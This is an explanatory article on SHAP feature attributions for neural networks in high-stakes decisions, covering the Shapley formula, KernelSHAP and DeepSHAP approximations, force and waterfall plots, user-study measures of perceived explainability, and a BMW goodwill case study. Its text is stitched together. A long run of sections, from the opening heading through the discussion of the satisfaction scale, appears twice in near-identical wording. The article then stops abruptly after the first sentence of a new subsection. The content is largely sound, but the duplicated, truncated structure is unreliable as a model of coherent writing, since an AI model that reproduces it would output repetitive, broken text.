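# SHAP explanations of neural networks in high-stakes decisions: perceived explainability, perceived accuracy and actual understanding

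## How SHAP explains a neural network, and how user studies measure the result

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods that splits one prediction of a machine-learning model into a contribution from each input feature. If a model puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 70 percent, SHAP assigns a number of percentage points to each input, such as age or blood pressure, and these add up to the difference between this patient's risk and the average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP is a kind of feature attribution, which is any explanation that scores each input for its part in a prediction. It is also a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure computes it for a trained model without changing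 the model.

Engineers often attach SHAP to neural networks, which tend to predict well on images and other complex data but work in ways people cannot follow. The network and its explanation together form an augmented network. This combination is most appealing when someone has to act on a prediction and answer for the result, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a fraud analyst deciding whether to freeze an account. These are high-stakes decisions, in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or safety. Whether a SHAP chart helps the person deciding depends on what its numbers mean and how that person interprets them.

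### Why the weights do not explain a prediction

A linear model can serve as its own explanation. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so a weight of 0.01 per year of age means that ten more years add 0.10 to any patient's score, whatever the other inputs are. Lundberg and Lee start from this case, writing that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

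A neural network has weights too, but it applies a non-linear function between one layer of sums and the next. For example, a unit might compute 2a + 3b − 4 from two inputs, a and b, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Raising a from 1 to 2 leaves the output at zero when b is 0, but increases it from 1 to 3 when b is 1. The weight on a is 2 in both cases, but its effect depends on b. In a working network, b would be the output of other units of the same kind, and so on back to the inputs.

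In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) trained one network with eight hidden layers (layers between input and output) on a table of 13 patient features, and another with 13 hidden layers on brain scans. They point out that the trained model contains a complete record of its computation, which one could trace in principle. The nesting of the layers makes this impractical for a human.

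### The Shapley value

SHAP sidesteps the weights and works from the model's outputs. In the picture that the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses, each feature value is a player in a game and the prediction is the payout. Imagine revealing a patient's features to the model one at a time and noting how far the prediction moves as each one arrives. The size of each move depends on the order, since blood pressure may matter more once the model has the patient's age. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of its moves over all possible orders:

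$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, and $F$ is the set of all $n$ features. $S$ is any set of features that does not contain $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The term $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change from adding $i$ to $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. It weights each change, and the large sigma adds up the weighted changes over every possible $S$.

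The resulting division has four properties. The contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction (efficiency). Two features get equal contributions if adding either one to any set of the other features changes the prediction by the same amount (symmetry). A feature that never changes the prediction, whatever else is known, gets zero (the dummy property). If a hospital adds two models' scores, each feature's contribution to the total is the sum of its contributions to the two scores (additivity). No other division has all four properties (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*).

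A game from Lundberg and Lee's paper illustrates these properties. Three men answer quiz questions and share a prize of one dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. They get five, four and none right, so the prize is five dollars. The formula gives the first man three dollars and the second two. These shares add up to the full prize, and the third man gets nothing because he could never have raised it.

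Lundberg and Lee derive uniqueness from a slightly different list of axioms. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness gives an absent feature a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's contribution must not fall. They argued that symmetry was redundant in this setting. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, examines that claim, supplies full proofs that the original lacked, and keeps symmetry among the axioms of the uniqueness theorem. This disagreement matters little to a user, but the theorem's narrow scope matters more. The theorem determines how to divide a total once every $v(S)$ is fixed, and it has no bearing on whether a person will read the division correctly.

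That second problem appears even with two features. Suppose a network predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and the average predicted risk is 0.20. The prediction for this patient is 0.30 when only age is known, 0.40 when only blood pressure is known, and 0.70 when both are known.

| Order in which the features become known | Age adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
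| Blood pressure first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Age gets (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20 and blood pressure gets (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30. Together they add up to the 0.50 rise from the average risk to this patient's risk.

Without the blood pressure reading, the network's prediction would fall by 0.40, to 0.30. A doctor who sees 0.30 beside blood pressure on the chart concludes that it would fall by only 0.30, to 0.40. The actual fall is larger than the bar because age and blood pressure interact. Age alone adds 0.10 and blood pressure alone adds 0.20, which would bring the risk to 0.50. The last 0.20 arises only when both features are present. The Shapley formula splits that 0.20 equally between the two bars, and the chart does not show that this amount depends on both features.

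A feature can even have a positive SHAP value when removing it would raise the score. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has either fever or cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. For a patient with both, SHAP assigns +1 to fever and +1 to cough, relative to a patient with no symptoms. Yet taking the fever away would raise the score from 2 to 5. The positive bar for fever is correct as an average over the orders in which the symptoms can be added, but it misleads anyone who reads it as the effect of removing the fever.

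A doctor could also misread the bar for blood pressure as showing what the network would predict if a drug lowered the patient's reading. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when the reading is unknown, which is different from when it is normal. For the effect of a lower reading, the doctor needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the prediction.

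### Simulating unknown features, and the cost of doing it

Most models cannot run with an input missing. A network trained on age and blood pressure, for example, needs a value for both. According to the SHAP software library's documentation, the usual solution is for the user to supply a background dataset, often a sample of the training data, from which the software takes values for the "missing" feature. To find the prediction with only age known, the software keeps the patient's age, fills in the blood pressure of each background patient in turn, runs the network each time and averages the outputs. The average of 0.20 in the example is calculated the same way, with both features filled in from the background dataset.

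Every bar is therefore relative to a comparison group. The same network gives a different chart for the same patient when the background is healthy adults than when it is hospital patients, because the starting point differs. The procedure also treats features as independent, so it may give the network combinations that rarely occur in life, such as a 71-year-old with the blood pressure of a 20-year-old. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, which would use only values that fit the known features, and adopt independence as an optional simplification. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, name the independence assumption as the main concern about the method. This concern is part of a wider dispute about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes.

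The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Each feature is either known or unknown, so $n$ features form $2^n$ possible sets. The two features in the example give only four sets. The 13 features of the heart-disease table that Herm and colleagues used give 8,192, and their brain scans, at 224 by 224 pixels, give $2^{50{,}176}$ if each pixel counts as a feature. For each set except the empty and the full one, the software must also run the model on every background row. With 13 features and 100 background rows, this comes to 819,000 runs for a single patient. ModelOriented, which publishes a SHAP package for the R language, advises against exact calculation above ten features. A general shortcut is unlikely. Hugh Chen notes in a thesis on estimating these values that computing them is NP-hard, and nobody has found a method for NP-hard problems that is fast in every case.

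SHAP software therefore approximates, and for neural networks Lundberg and Lee proposed two routes.

KernelSHAP works with any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs. It draws a sample of feature sets, estimates the prediction for each one with background data, and then fits a linear equation in which every feature is either on (1) or off (0). The coefficients of that equation are the estimated Shapley values. An earlier method, LIME, also fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, but chooses by rule of thumb how heavily to weight each sampled point. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting yields the Shapley values:

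$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of different sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. Small and large sets count for more because, as the documentation of the Alibi library explains, most of the information about a feature comes from leaving it out alone or putting it in alone. The empty and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the equation to match the average prediction and the patient's own prediction exactly.

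In the age and blood pressure example, the fitted equation must therefore give 0.20 with both features off and 0.70 with both on, and come as close as possible to the network's 0.30 for age alone and 0.40 for blood pressure alone. The best fit has coefficients of 0.20 for age and 0.30 for blood pressure, which are the Shapley values. This equation gives 0.40 for age alone, where the network gives 0.30. The doctor's mistake is the same error, and it occurs because the linear equation has no interaction term.

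The quality of the estimate depends on how many sets the software samples. By default, the version of KernelSHAP in the RAPIDS software library evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features, or 2,074 times for the heart-disease table. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits. Two runs on the same patient can give somewhat different results. Alibi's documentation recommends using a method that exploits the structure of the specific type of model when such a method exists.

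DeepSHAP is such a method for neural networks. It adapts DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input and passes the difference backwards, layer by layer. Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly for simple parts of the network that are linear, take a maximum or have only one input. DeepSHAP turns each of these values into a multiplier, the contribution per unit of difference from the reference. It then multiplies along each path from output to input and adds up the paths. If the multiplier from blood pressure to a hidden unit is 0.5 and the multiplier from that unit to the output is 0.4, blood pressure contributes 0.2 per unit along this path, and a reading 1.5 units above the reference contributes 0.3. The result for the whole network is approximate, even when the values for its parts are exact, because chaining the parts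 treats each one as linear.

The original version used the average input as its reference, which may not resemble any real case. For example, an average patient may be 48 percent male. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) replaced that single reference with a whole background distribution. According to SHAP's current documentation, which describes this version of the method, 100 random background samples give a good estimate of the expected values and 1,000 give a very good one. The computation required increases in proportion to the number of samples.

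Many user studies explain decision trees or large collections of trees rather than neural networks. SHAP algorithms for trees are faster and more accurate than the approximations used for networks. The charts look the same, so these studies are still relevant to how people read SHAP, but they cannot measure what those approximations add to the difficulty.

### What a user sees

Few users meet the numbers in a list. SHAP software draws them, and three designs recur.

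A force plot shows the contributions along one horizontal line. Features that push the prediction up appear in red, features that push it down appear in blue, and the two groups meet at the prediction. Labels give each feature's name and value. Snowflake's *Force plots* documentation describes a default that hides any feature accounting for less than 5 percent of the total absolute contribution.

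The waterfall plot shows the same information in rows. It starts at the bottom with the expected output over the background data. Each row above moves the value right in red or left in blue, and the top row ends at the prediction. For the patient above, the plot would start at 0.20 and reach 0.70 with two red bars. SHAP's *waterfall plot* demonstrates the chart with a tree-based model of income. In its example, a person's recorded capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers the predicted chance of a high income. The chart attributes the drop to the gain but gives no reason for it. The page calls this result interesting and says that explaining it would require a closer look at the data.

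Two defaults in that demonstration affect what a lay user can learn from the plot. First, the plot shows at most ten rows and merges the least influential features into one row. Second, the scale is in log-odds, a transformed version of probability on which equal steps do not mean equal changes in risk. A bar of length 1 raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 90 percent only to 96 percent. A doctor who reads log-odds as percentage points will be wrong by an amount that varies from patient to patient.

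For images, the features are pixels, and the user gets a heat map. In the SHAP project's digit example, the map lies over a faint grey copy of the picture, with red pixels raising the model's output and blue pixels lowering it. Each of the ten possible digits has its own map. Blank areas can also be important, such as the empty middle of a handwritten zero. A radiologist looking at such a map of a scan can see where the influential pixels are but has to work out what they mean medically.

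### What the studies measure

Researchers who test these displays on people measure four kinds of outcome, which are easily confused under the word "explainability": satisfaction with the explanation, the user's mental model (a working understanding of the system), trust, and the joint performance of user and system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), an influential account of measurement, hypothesizes that good, satisfying explanations help users form a sound mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. A study that measures only satisfaction has to assume that the other outcomes follow. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), still lists all four as separate things to assess.

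Perceived explainability is how well users say a model or a prediction is explained. The standard instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale of Hoffman and colleagues, who define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. Its eight items ask users to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that the explanation helps them understand how the tool works, is satisfying, is sufficiently detailed, is complete, tells them how to use the tool, is useful for their goals, shows how accurate the tool is, and lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to. None of these items has a right answer, so a user who misreads every bar in a SHAP chart can still sincerely give the top rating on all eight.

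The evidence for the scale is mixed. Its items showed good internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86) when 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers judged them. The test of whether it separates good explanations from bad ones used only eight volunteers and found a large but only marginally significant difference. Other scales are not obviously better validated. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, a 2024 proposal for a new questionnaire, reports that the ten-item System Causability Scale had been validated only in one small medical pilot.

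## How SHAP explains a neural network, and how user studies measure the result

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that splits a machine-learning model's prediction into a contribution from each input feature. If a model puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 70 percent, SHAP calculates how many percentage points age, blood pressure and each of the other features contributed. These contributions add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP is a kind of feature attribution, which is any explanation that scores each input for its part in a prediction. It is also a post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure computes it after the model has been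 trained, without changing the model.

Engineers often use SHAP to explain neural networks, which tend to predict well on images and other complex data but work in ways people cannot follow. The network and its explanation together form an augmented network. The combination appeals most when someone must act on a prediction and answer for the result, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a fraud analyst deciding whether to freeze an account. These are high-stakes decisions, in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or safety. Whether a SHAP chart helps depends on what its numbers mean and how the decision-maker interprets them.

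### Why the weights do not explain a prediction

Lundberg and Lee start with simple models and write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so a weight of 0.01 per year of age means that ten more years add 0.10 to the score for every patient, whatever the other inputs are.

A neural network also has weights, but it applies a non-linear function between one layer of sums and the next. For example, a unit might compute 2a + 3b − 4 from two inputs, a and b, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Raising a from 1 to 2 leaves the output at 0 when b is 0, but raises it from 1 to 3 when b is 1. The weight on a is 2 in both cases, but its effect depends on b. In a working network, b would itself be the output of other such units, and so on back to the inputs.

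In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) trained one network with eight hidden layers (layers between input and output) on a table of 13 patient features, and another with 13 hidden layers on brain scans. They point out that the trained model contains its whole computation and that one could in principle trace it. The nested layers make that impractical for a person.

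### The Shapley value

SHAP sidesteps the weights and works from the model's outputs. In the picture that the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses, each feature value is a player in a game and the prediction is the payout. Imagine revealing a patient's features to the model one at a time and noting how far the prediction moves as each one arrives. The size of each move depends on the order, since blood pressure may matter more once the model has the patient's age. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of its moves over all possible orders:

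$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ is any set of features that does not contain $i$, including the empty set. The number of features in $S$ is $|S|$. The expected prediction when the model has only the features in $S$ is $v(S)$, so the square bracket is the change from adding $i$ to $S$. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The large sigma adds up the changes, each weighted by this fraction, over every possible $S$.

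The resulting division is the only one that has all four of the following properties, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* sets out. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction (efficiency). Two features get equal contributions if adding either one to any set of other features would change the prediction by the same amount (symmetry). A feature that never changes the prediction, whatever other features the model has, gets zero (the dummy property). If a hospital adds together the scores of two models, each feature's contribution to the combined score is the sum of its contributions to the two scores (additivity).

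A small game from Lundberg and Lee's paper illustrates the properties. Three men take a quiz and share a prize of one dollar for each question the highest scorer gets right. They get five, four and zero right, so the prize is five dollars. The formula gives the first man three dollars and the second two, which add up to the whole prize. The third man gets nothing because he did nothing to raise the prize.

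Lundberg and Lee derive uniqueness from slightly different axioms. The first is local accuracy, which is another name for efficiency. The second is missingness, which gives an absent feature zero. The third is consistency, which requires that a feature's contribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. They considered symmetry redundant in this setting. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, examines that claim, supplies full proofs that the original lacked, and includes symmetry among the axioms of the uniqueness theorem. This point matters little to a user. The theorem's narrow scope matters more. It determines how to divide a total once every $v(S)$ has a value, but not whether a person will read the division correctly.

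SHAP values are easy to misread even when a model has only two features. Suppose a network predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and the average predicted risk is 0.20. The prediction for this patient is 0.30 when only age is known, 0.40 when only blood pressure is known, and 0.70 when both are known.

| Order in which the features become known | Age adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
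| Age first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Blood pressure first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Age gets (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20 and blood pressure gets (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30. These add up to 0.50, the rise from the average risk to this patient's risk.

Suppose a doctor sees 0.30 beside blood pressure on the chart and concludes that the network would have predicted a risk of 0.40 without the blood pressure reading. It would actually have predicted 0.30, because removing the reading lowers the prediction from 0.70 by 0.40, more than the bar shows. The difference comes from an interaction between age and blood pressure. Age alone adds 0.10 and blood pressure alone adds 0.20, which would bring the risk to 0.50, but having both features present adds another 0.20. The Shapley formula splits that extra 0.20 equally between the two bars, and the chart doesn't show that it depends on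 both features.

A feature can even have a positive SHAP value when removing it would raise the model's output. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. Starting from no symptoms, the formula gives a patient who has both +1 for fever and +1 for cough. But removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. The +1 for fever is correct as an average over the orders in which the symptoms can be added, but it misleads anyone who reads it as the effect of removing the fever.

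Doctors can also misread the bar for blood pressure when considering treatment. The bar compares the patient's reading with an unknown one, not a normal one, so it doesn't show what the network would predict if a drug lowered the reading. Doctors would need a counterfactual explanation for that, which shows what change in the inputs would have changed the prediction.

### Simulating unknown features, and the cost of doing it

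Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a network trained on age and blood pressure needs a value for both. The SHAP software library's documentation describes the usual solution, which is to replace the "missing" feature with its values from a background dataset supplied by the user. To find the prediction with only age known, the software keeps the patient's age, fills in each background patient's blood pressure in turn, runs the network each time and averages the outputs. The average of 0.20 in the example is calculated the same way, with both features filled in.

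Every bar is therefore relative to a comparison group. The same patient and network can give different charts against a background of healthy adults and a background of hospital patients, because the starting point differs. The procedure also treats features as independent, so the network may be given combinations that seldom occur in life, such as a patient of 71 with the blood pressure of someone of 20. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, which would use only values that fit the known features, and adopt independence as an optional simplification. In *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023) name the independence assumption as the main concern about the method. The assumption also contributes to a wider dispute about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes.

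The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Each feature is either known or unknown, so $n$ features form $2^n$ possible sets. The two features in the example give only four sets. The 13 features of the heart-disease table that Herm and colleagues used give 8,192, and their brain scans, at 224 by 224 pixels, give $2^{50176}$ if each pixel counts as a feature. For each set except the empty and full ones, the software must run the model on every background row, so 13 features and 100 background rows require 819,000 runs for a single patient. ModelOriented, which publishes a SHAP package for R, advises against exact calculation above ten features. A general shortcut is unlikely because computing SHAP values is NP-hard, as Hugh Chen notes in a thesis on estimating them. Nobody has found a method that solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

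SHAP software therefore approximates, and for neural networks Lundberg and Lee proposed two routes.

KernelSHAP works with any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs. It draws a sample of feature sets, estimates the prediction for each one with background data, and then fits a linear equation in which every feature is either on (1) or off (0). The coefficients of that equation are the estimated Shapley values. An earlier method, LIME, also fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, but chooses by rule of thumb how heavily to weight each sampled point. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting yields the Shapley values:

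$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of different sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. Small and large sets count for more because, as the documentation of the Alibi library explains, most of the information about a feature comes from leaving it out alone or putting it in alone. The empty and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the equation to match the average prediction and the patient's own prediction exactly.

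In the age and blood pressure example, the fitted equation must therefore give 0.20 with both features off and 0.70 with both on, while coming as close as possible to 0.30 with only age on and 0.40 with only blood pressure on. The best fit has coefficients of 0.20 for age and 0.30 for blood pressure, which equal their Shapley values. With only age on, the equation gives 0.40, but the network gives 0.30. The doctor's mistake is this same error, which arises because the linear equation has no term for an interaction.

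The quality of the estimate depends partly on how many sets the software samples. By default, a version of KernelSHAP from RAPIDS, another software library, evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features, or 2,074 times for the heart-disease table. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits. Two runs on the same patient can give somewhat different results. Where possible, Alibi's documentation recommends methods that use the structure of a specific type of model.

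DeepSHAP is one such method for neural networks. It adapts DeepLIFT, a technique that compares the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input and passes the difference backwards, layer by layer. Shapley values are easy to work out exactly for the simple parts of a network that are linear, take a maximum or have only one input. DeepSHAP converts each of these values into a multiplier, the contribution per unit of difference from the reference. It then multiplies the multipliers along each path from output to input and adds the products. If the multiplier from blood pressure to a hidden unit is 0.5 and the multiplier from that unit to the output is 0.4, blood pressure contributes 0.2 per unit along this path, and a reading 1.5 units above the reference contributes 0.30. Because this chaining treats each part as linear, the values for the whole network are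 approximate even when those for its parts are exact.

The original version used the average input as its reference, which may not resemble any real case. For example, an average patient may be 48 percent male. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) replaced that average with a whole background distribution. According to the current SHAP documentation, which describes this version, 100 random background samples give a good estimate of the expected values and 1,000 give a very good one. The amount of computation increases in proportion to the number of samples.

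Many user studies use neither route. They explain decision trees or large collections of trees, for which faster and more accurate SHAP algorithms exist. The charts look the same, so these studies are still relevant to how people read SHAP, but they can't measure how much difficulty the approximations for networks add.

### What a user sees

SHAP software usually draws the numbers, and three designs recur.

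A force plot shows the features' contributions along one horizontal line. Features that push the prediction up appear in red, features that push it down appear in blue, and the two groups meet at the prediction. Labels give each feature's name and value. The documentation for Snowflake's *Force plots* describes a default setting that hides any feature with less than 5 percent of the total absolute contribution.

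The waterfall plot shows the same information in rows. It starts at the bottom with the expected output over the background data. Each row above moves the value right with a red bar or left with a blue one, and the top row ends at the prediction. For the patient above, the plot would start at 0.20 and reach 0.70 through two red bars. SHAP's *waterfall plot* page demonstrates the method with a tree-based model of income. One person had a capital gain of 2,174 dollars, which sharply lowered the predicted chance of a high income, though most people would expect the opposite. According to the page, finding out why would take a deeper look at the data.

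Two defaults in that demonstration affect what a lay user can learn from the plot. The plot shows at most ten rows, merging the least influential features into one. It also uses log-odds, a transformed version of probability in which equal steps do not mean equal changes in risk. A bar of length 1 raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 90 percent only to 96 percent. A doctor who reads log-odds as percentage points will be wrong by an amount that varies from patient to patient.

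For images, the features are pixels and the explanation is a heat map. In the SHAP project's digit example, each of the ten possible digits has its own map, laid over a faint grey copy of the picture. Red pixels raise the model's output for that digit and blue pixels lower it. Blank areas can matter too, such as the empty middle of a handwritten zero. A heat map of a scan shows a radiologist which pixels influenced the model, but the radiologist has to work out what they mean medically.

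### What the studies measure

User studies of these displays measure four kinds of outcome, which are easily conflated under the word "explainability". In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that most of these outcomes are causally linked. Good and satisfying explanations help users form a sound mental model (a working understanding of the system), which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), still lists satisfaction, mental models, trust and joint performance as separate things to assess. A study that measures only how good and satisfying the explanations are has to assume that the other outcomes follow.

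Perceived explainability is how highly users rate the explanation of a model or prediction. Hoffman and colleagues developed a widely used questionnaire to measure it, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. Users rate their agreement with eight items from 1 to 5. Six items cover whether the explanation shows how the tool works, is satisfying, is sufficiently detailed, is complete, shows how to use the tool, and is useful for the user's goals. The other two cover whether it shows how accurate the tool is and helps the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to. Because none of the items has a right answer, a user who misreads every bar in a SHAP chart can still honestly give the explanation the highest rating on all eight.

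The evidence for the scale itself is mixed. Its items had good internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86). But the test of whether it separates good explanations from bad ones had only eight volunteers, and the difference, though large, was only marginally significant. Other questionnaires have similar weaknesses. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the evidence for the ten-item System Causability Scale comes from one small pilot in medicine. Herm and colleagues asked for a single overall rating from 1 to 7, and state that they measured perception, not understanding or task performance.

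Perceived predictive performance is how accurate or useful users believe the model to be. It differs from measured accuracy, which is the share of test cases the model gets right. Herm and colleagues measured accuracy by repeatedly training each model on part of the data and testing it on the rest, and they did not show participants the figures. Their study can therefore compare measured accuracy with perceived explainability, but it cannot show whether an explanation makes a network seem more accurate. Questions that could show this are usually part of trust questionnaires. In the one Hoffman and colleagues recommend, users say whether the tool works well, whether they can count on it to be correct, and whether it would do better than a novice. A SHAP chart gives them almost no information on these points, because its bars add up in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong.

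A test of understanding has right and wrong answers. One could ask the doctor in the example what the network would predict if blood pressure were unknown. The correct answer is 0.30, and a doctor who answers 0.40 has subtracted the blood pressure bar. In a 2021 experiment reported in *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik had 16 people explore SHAP explanations of a tree-based model of loan defaults. They first rated their own understanding on a seven-point scale, then predicted the model's output for six loan requests. The self-rating measures perceived explainability, even though it is worded as a question about understanding. Only the prediction task tests understanding. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions direct knowledge tests and asking people why a system might fail.

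A participant in such a test may guess the output from general knowledge of loans without reading the chart, so a study needs a comparison group that sees no explanation.

Decision quality is how well the person and the model decide together, such as whether the doctor treats the right patients or the analyst freezes the right accounts. Researchers score the final decisions against the truth, and often measure reliance too. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the model's. A doctor who first puts a risk at 0.40, sees the network's 0.70 and settles on 0.55 has moved half the way, which is a weight of 0.5. A high weight is good only if the model's advice is good. Similarly, *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation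 should raise trust only where the system is trustworthy.

The stakes in such experiments are usually imaginary. Herm and colleagues asked medical students to imagine being a physician who could not delegate the case, and Chromik's participants played private lenders on a fictional platform. No patient or borrower suffered from a careless answer. People who faced real consequences for an error might study the same chart longer or trust it less.

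## The case for adding SHAP to an accurate neural network

Supporters of SHAP argue that accurate models are often hard to interpret. Lundberg and Lee write that "the highest accuracy for large modern datasets is often achieved by complex models", which even experts struggle to interpret. Some organisations accept a less accurate linear model because people can interpret it. Lundberg and Lee argue that the growth of large datasets has increased the benefits of complex models, so organisations now lose more by giving them up.

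In high-stakes work, using a less accurate model means more wrong decisions. Suppose a network reads 95 of every 100 scans correctly, while the best interpretable model (one whose own structure a person can follow) reads 85 correctly. A hospital that picks the interpretable model accepts ten more wrong readings per 100 scans. The real gap depends on the data, and Herm and colleagues measured it for a table of patient data and for brain scans.

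Adding SHAP to the network doesn't change its predictions, so its measured accuracy stays the same. With KernelSHAP, the hospital can add explanations to a network already in use.

The hospital can also keep the same kind of chart when a neural network replaces its linear model, so staff who know the chart will recognise the layout. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. If the weight is 0.01 per year of age, a patient 20 years older than average gets a bar of 0.20 for age.

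Accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on the predictions. Supporters of explanations argue that people tend to ignore advice they cannot explain. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, describe a reluctance to use machine learning where errors have severe consequences. They think people trust a model less when nobody can analyse its behaviour. Lundberg and Lee claim that interpreting a prediction correctly "engenders appropriate user trust".

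The argument depends on the word "appropriate". Suppose the doctor reads 85 of the 100 scans correctly without help. If an explanation persuades her to follow the network every time, she gets 95 right. She does better still if she follows it except when she catches some of its five errors. But if the explanation persuades her to follow the network only on those five scans, and she would have read them correctly herself, her score falls to 80. Supporters therefore need to show not only that explanations raise trust, but also that the extra trust goes mostly to correct predictions.

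### Evidence from a car manufacturer

Haas and colleagues tested the adoption argument at BMW, where assessors decide how much the company will contribute to a customer's repair costs as goodwill. Staff were reluctant to rely on an existing black-box model that suggested contributions to labour and parts. The researchers added KernelSHAP, using 100 data rows and 3,000 samples per explanation. Each explanation took about 25 seconds and up to 10 gigabytes of memory, which was acceptable because assessors did not need the explanation immediately. The same procedure would work on a neural network.

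The researchers then surveyed 23 people: 11 users of the model, six builders, and six from a group that included managers and business specialists. They were offered four designs and preferred text to graphics, although the text ranked the features but could not show how much each one contributed. The median answer was "Agree" to each of three statements: that the explanation had increased their trust, that they would follow the suggested contribution because of it, and that it would help them finish faster.

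These answers are ratings of trust and expected usefulness. The survey did not test understanding or measure decisions, and it had no comparison group without explanations. Haas and colleagues believe that involving staff in the design also improved attitudes, so SHAP's own effect is unknown. They found no significant difference between the three groups and concluded that all of them agreed, but with groups this small, the test could easily have missed a difference.

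Haas and colleagues also report that a separate technical evaluation confirmed that the explanation method is faithful and stable. Such an evaluation compares explanations with the model, so it cannot show whether assessors interpret the explanations correctly. The favoured text also omits the size of each contribution, so an assessor cannot tell whether the top feature counted slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

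BMW funded the research and employed two of the five authors, although the paper states that the company had no role in the study's design or analysis. The authors warn that greater trust may lead to over-reliance and suggest monitoring the assessors' decisions for it. The three survey statements could not reveal over-reliance because they did not separate good suggestions from bad ones.

### Why SHAP rather than another attribution

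Supporters have a mathematical reason for choosing SHAP over other feature attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one amount for each feature. All six satisfy missingness, so by the uniqueness theorem, any that departs from Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

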